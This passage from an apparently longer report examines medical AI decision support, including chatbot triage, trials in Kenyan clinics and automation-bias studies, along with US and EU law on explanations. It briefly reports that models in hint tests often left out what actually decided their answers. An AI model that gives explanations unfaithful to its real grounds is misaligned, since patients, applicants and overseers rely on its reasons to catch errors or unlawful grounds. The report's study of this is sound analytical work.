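| Grok 4.1 | 34 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

The chatbots that named more warning signs also gave safer advice, so what a model writes about a case may be of some use to a reviewer. The confidence a model reports may help too. *ELICITED* (2026) compares models' urgency ratings with those in hospital records. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency than when they were right. A hospital could have a nurse review the cases where these models report low confidence. Other models did not report lower confidence when they made this error.

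A product can also lean towards caution, as Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* about a tool designed for physicians.

### What happened to clinicians and patients

Good advice from a chatbot can greatly improve a beginner's diagnoses. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with access to a language model named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, against 32.4 per cent for those without. But the students worked on written cases with known diagnoses, and no patient's health depended on the students' answers.

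The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its clinicians use a tool that reads their notes during a visit and compares them with national guidelines. The tool shows a green, yellow or red alert, and the clinician decides whether to act on it, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

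*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and it found no serious harm caused by the tool.

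Yet the University of Birmingham, which led the trial, reported that clinicians' notes and recommendations improved. One possible reason for the gap between better decisions and patient outcomes is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides, so even a real improvement in decisions would prevent few failures. Someone who accepts the argument for emulation would still have to decide whether to count the improvement in decisions or the effect on patients. A hospital could have sound evidence of better decisions and still not know whether its patients are healthier. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) reviews 11 studies, only five of which measured effects on patients.

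The Kenyan clinics also provide a test of human review. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes, so the clinicians kept out fewer than half. In 118 visits, the tool completely removed a risk from the clinician's own first notes. If the risks were similar in size, the tool may have prevented more harm than it caused.

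### Whether seeing the reasons helps

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, argues that clinicians need to see a model's reasoning to resolve disagreements between its suggestions and their own. Experiments can give clinicians faulty advice with and without reasons to test whether they can resolve such disagreements.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Some then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Half of the clinicians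 also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps marked areas that had nothing to do with the lungs or heart, so anyone who understood these explanations could see the fault. The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased. A written explanation might have warned them better than a coloured patch on an X-ray, so the result does not apply directly to chatbots.

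Text can mislead doctors as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw ChatGPT's advice without planted errors scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73 per cent. No group saw the same faulty advice without its supporting text, so the trial can't show whether the text made the problem worse.

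Readers also differ in how well they can judge reasons. In the picture quiz, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4's reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. This may be because some specialties had clearer questions. But if the pattern holds generally, the doctors who most need a chatbot's help are the least able to notice when its reasons are bad, and patients are even less able to.

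### Two ways to satisfy American law

American law treats software for doctors differently depending on whether they can check the reasons for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software that gives recommendations to health professionals as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

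Software that fails a criterion can still be legal. It may count as a device, and the maker of a new high-risk device must give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. An accurate program can meet that standard with clinical evidence even if nobody can follow its reasoning. The law therefore allows for both arguments in this report, since a maker can either let doctors check the basis of each recommendation or show that the product works.

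The FDA's guidance on the fourth criterion, revised in January 2026, complicates the first option. It recommends that makers describe the software's logic and data in plain language and report the results of its validation studies, so doctors are supposed to judge a recommendation partly by how the software performed in those studies. The guidance also excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the recommendation. The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so a tool that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

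The criterion does not clearly require faithful reasons. If a chatbot recommends a drug and cites the patient's kidney function and a published guideline, the doctor can check both and decide whether they support the recommendation, even if the chatbot chose the drug in some other way. But she would be relying on her own review, and a hurried review may be no better than the one that let most of the harmful advice into the Kenyan notes.

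### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also contains both kinds of rule. Article 15, on performance, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. Article 86, on reasons, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

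Article 86 applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is not on that list. When it is high-risk, that is usually because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. So a patient might have a right to an explanation of a triage decision that made her wait, but not of why diagnostic software classified her scan as normal.

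Under the 2024 Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those covered by Annex III. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so few systems would clearly fall under it until the classification rules took effect.

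People in the EU already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. When a decision with serious effects is fully automated, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy.

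The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much a change in her data would have altered the result might be enough. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the court or regulator, which would weigh her rights against the agency's.

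The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible explanation of why someone might be a bad credit risk would not meet it if the system had based its decision on other grounds. This is a serious problem for a lender that asks a chatbot to assess applicants and then explain its decisions, since the models in the hint tests often left out what had decided their answers.

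The Court's suggestion about changed data offers a way around this. A lender can run the assessment again with a higher income or without an old debt and see whether the result changes. Researchers use the same method to test whether a model used Texas as an intermediate step, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers. But a model may respond to a combination of details that nobody thinks to vary, and a chatbot may give different answers to the same application.

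The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so it does not normally apply when a doctor considers a chatbot's advice and then decides for herself. The Court narrowed this gap for credit in 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when a person at the lender signs the refusal.

### Reasons for an accurate decision

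Even if a lender's system is right about 99 per cent of applicants, a refused applicant may have grounds to complain, because the system could be wrong about her. Suppose the lender refused her because its records include a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. She is the person most likely to notice the mistake, but only if she learns that the debt was the reason. This is still an argument about accuracy, since explanations would help to find the errors in the other 1 per cent of cases.

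Other arguments hold even if the decision was correct. Suppose she would have failed to repay, and the system predicted this from her two missed rent payments. If she knows that, she can catch up on her rent and apply again next year. Without a reason, she doesn't know what to change. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations of this kind to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them. On her view, a bank wrongs its customers by withholding its reasons, even if its decisions are accurate.

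An accurate decision can also rest on a ground that the law forbids. For years, European car insurers charged young women less than young men because sound statistics showed that young women had fewer accidents. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled against such pricing on the principle of equal treatment, and since December 2012 insurers have had to charge new customers of both sexes the same. Checking only whether the insurers' predictions came true would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in what the predictions were based on.

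In medicine, the patient may want to weigh the risks differently. A chatbot could correctly put the chance of an emergency at 10 per cent and advise staying at home because it treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a wasted trip. A patient who lives alone, two hours from the nearest hospital, may think it is fifty times as bad. By that weighting, any chance above about 2 per cent justifies the trip, so she should go. She can work that out only if someone tells her the probability and the trade-off behind the advice.

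These arguments do not all require the same kind of explanation. The applicant with someone else's debt needs to know which facts the lender used. The patient needs a probability and a value judgment, but she doesn't need to know how the network computed the probability. Detecting an illegal ground is harder, because a company could give a valid, lawful reason for a decision that its system made on another basis. Only a faithful explanation, or a test that changes the forbidden detail and compares the results, would reveal the illegal ground.
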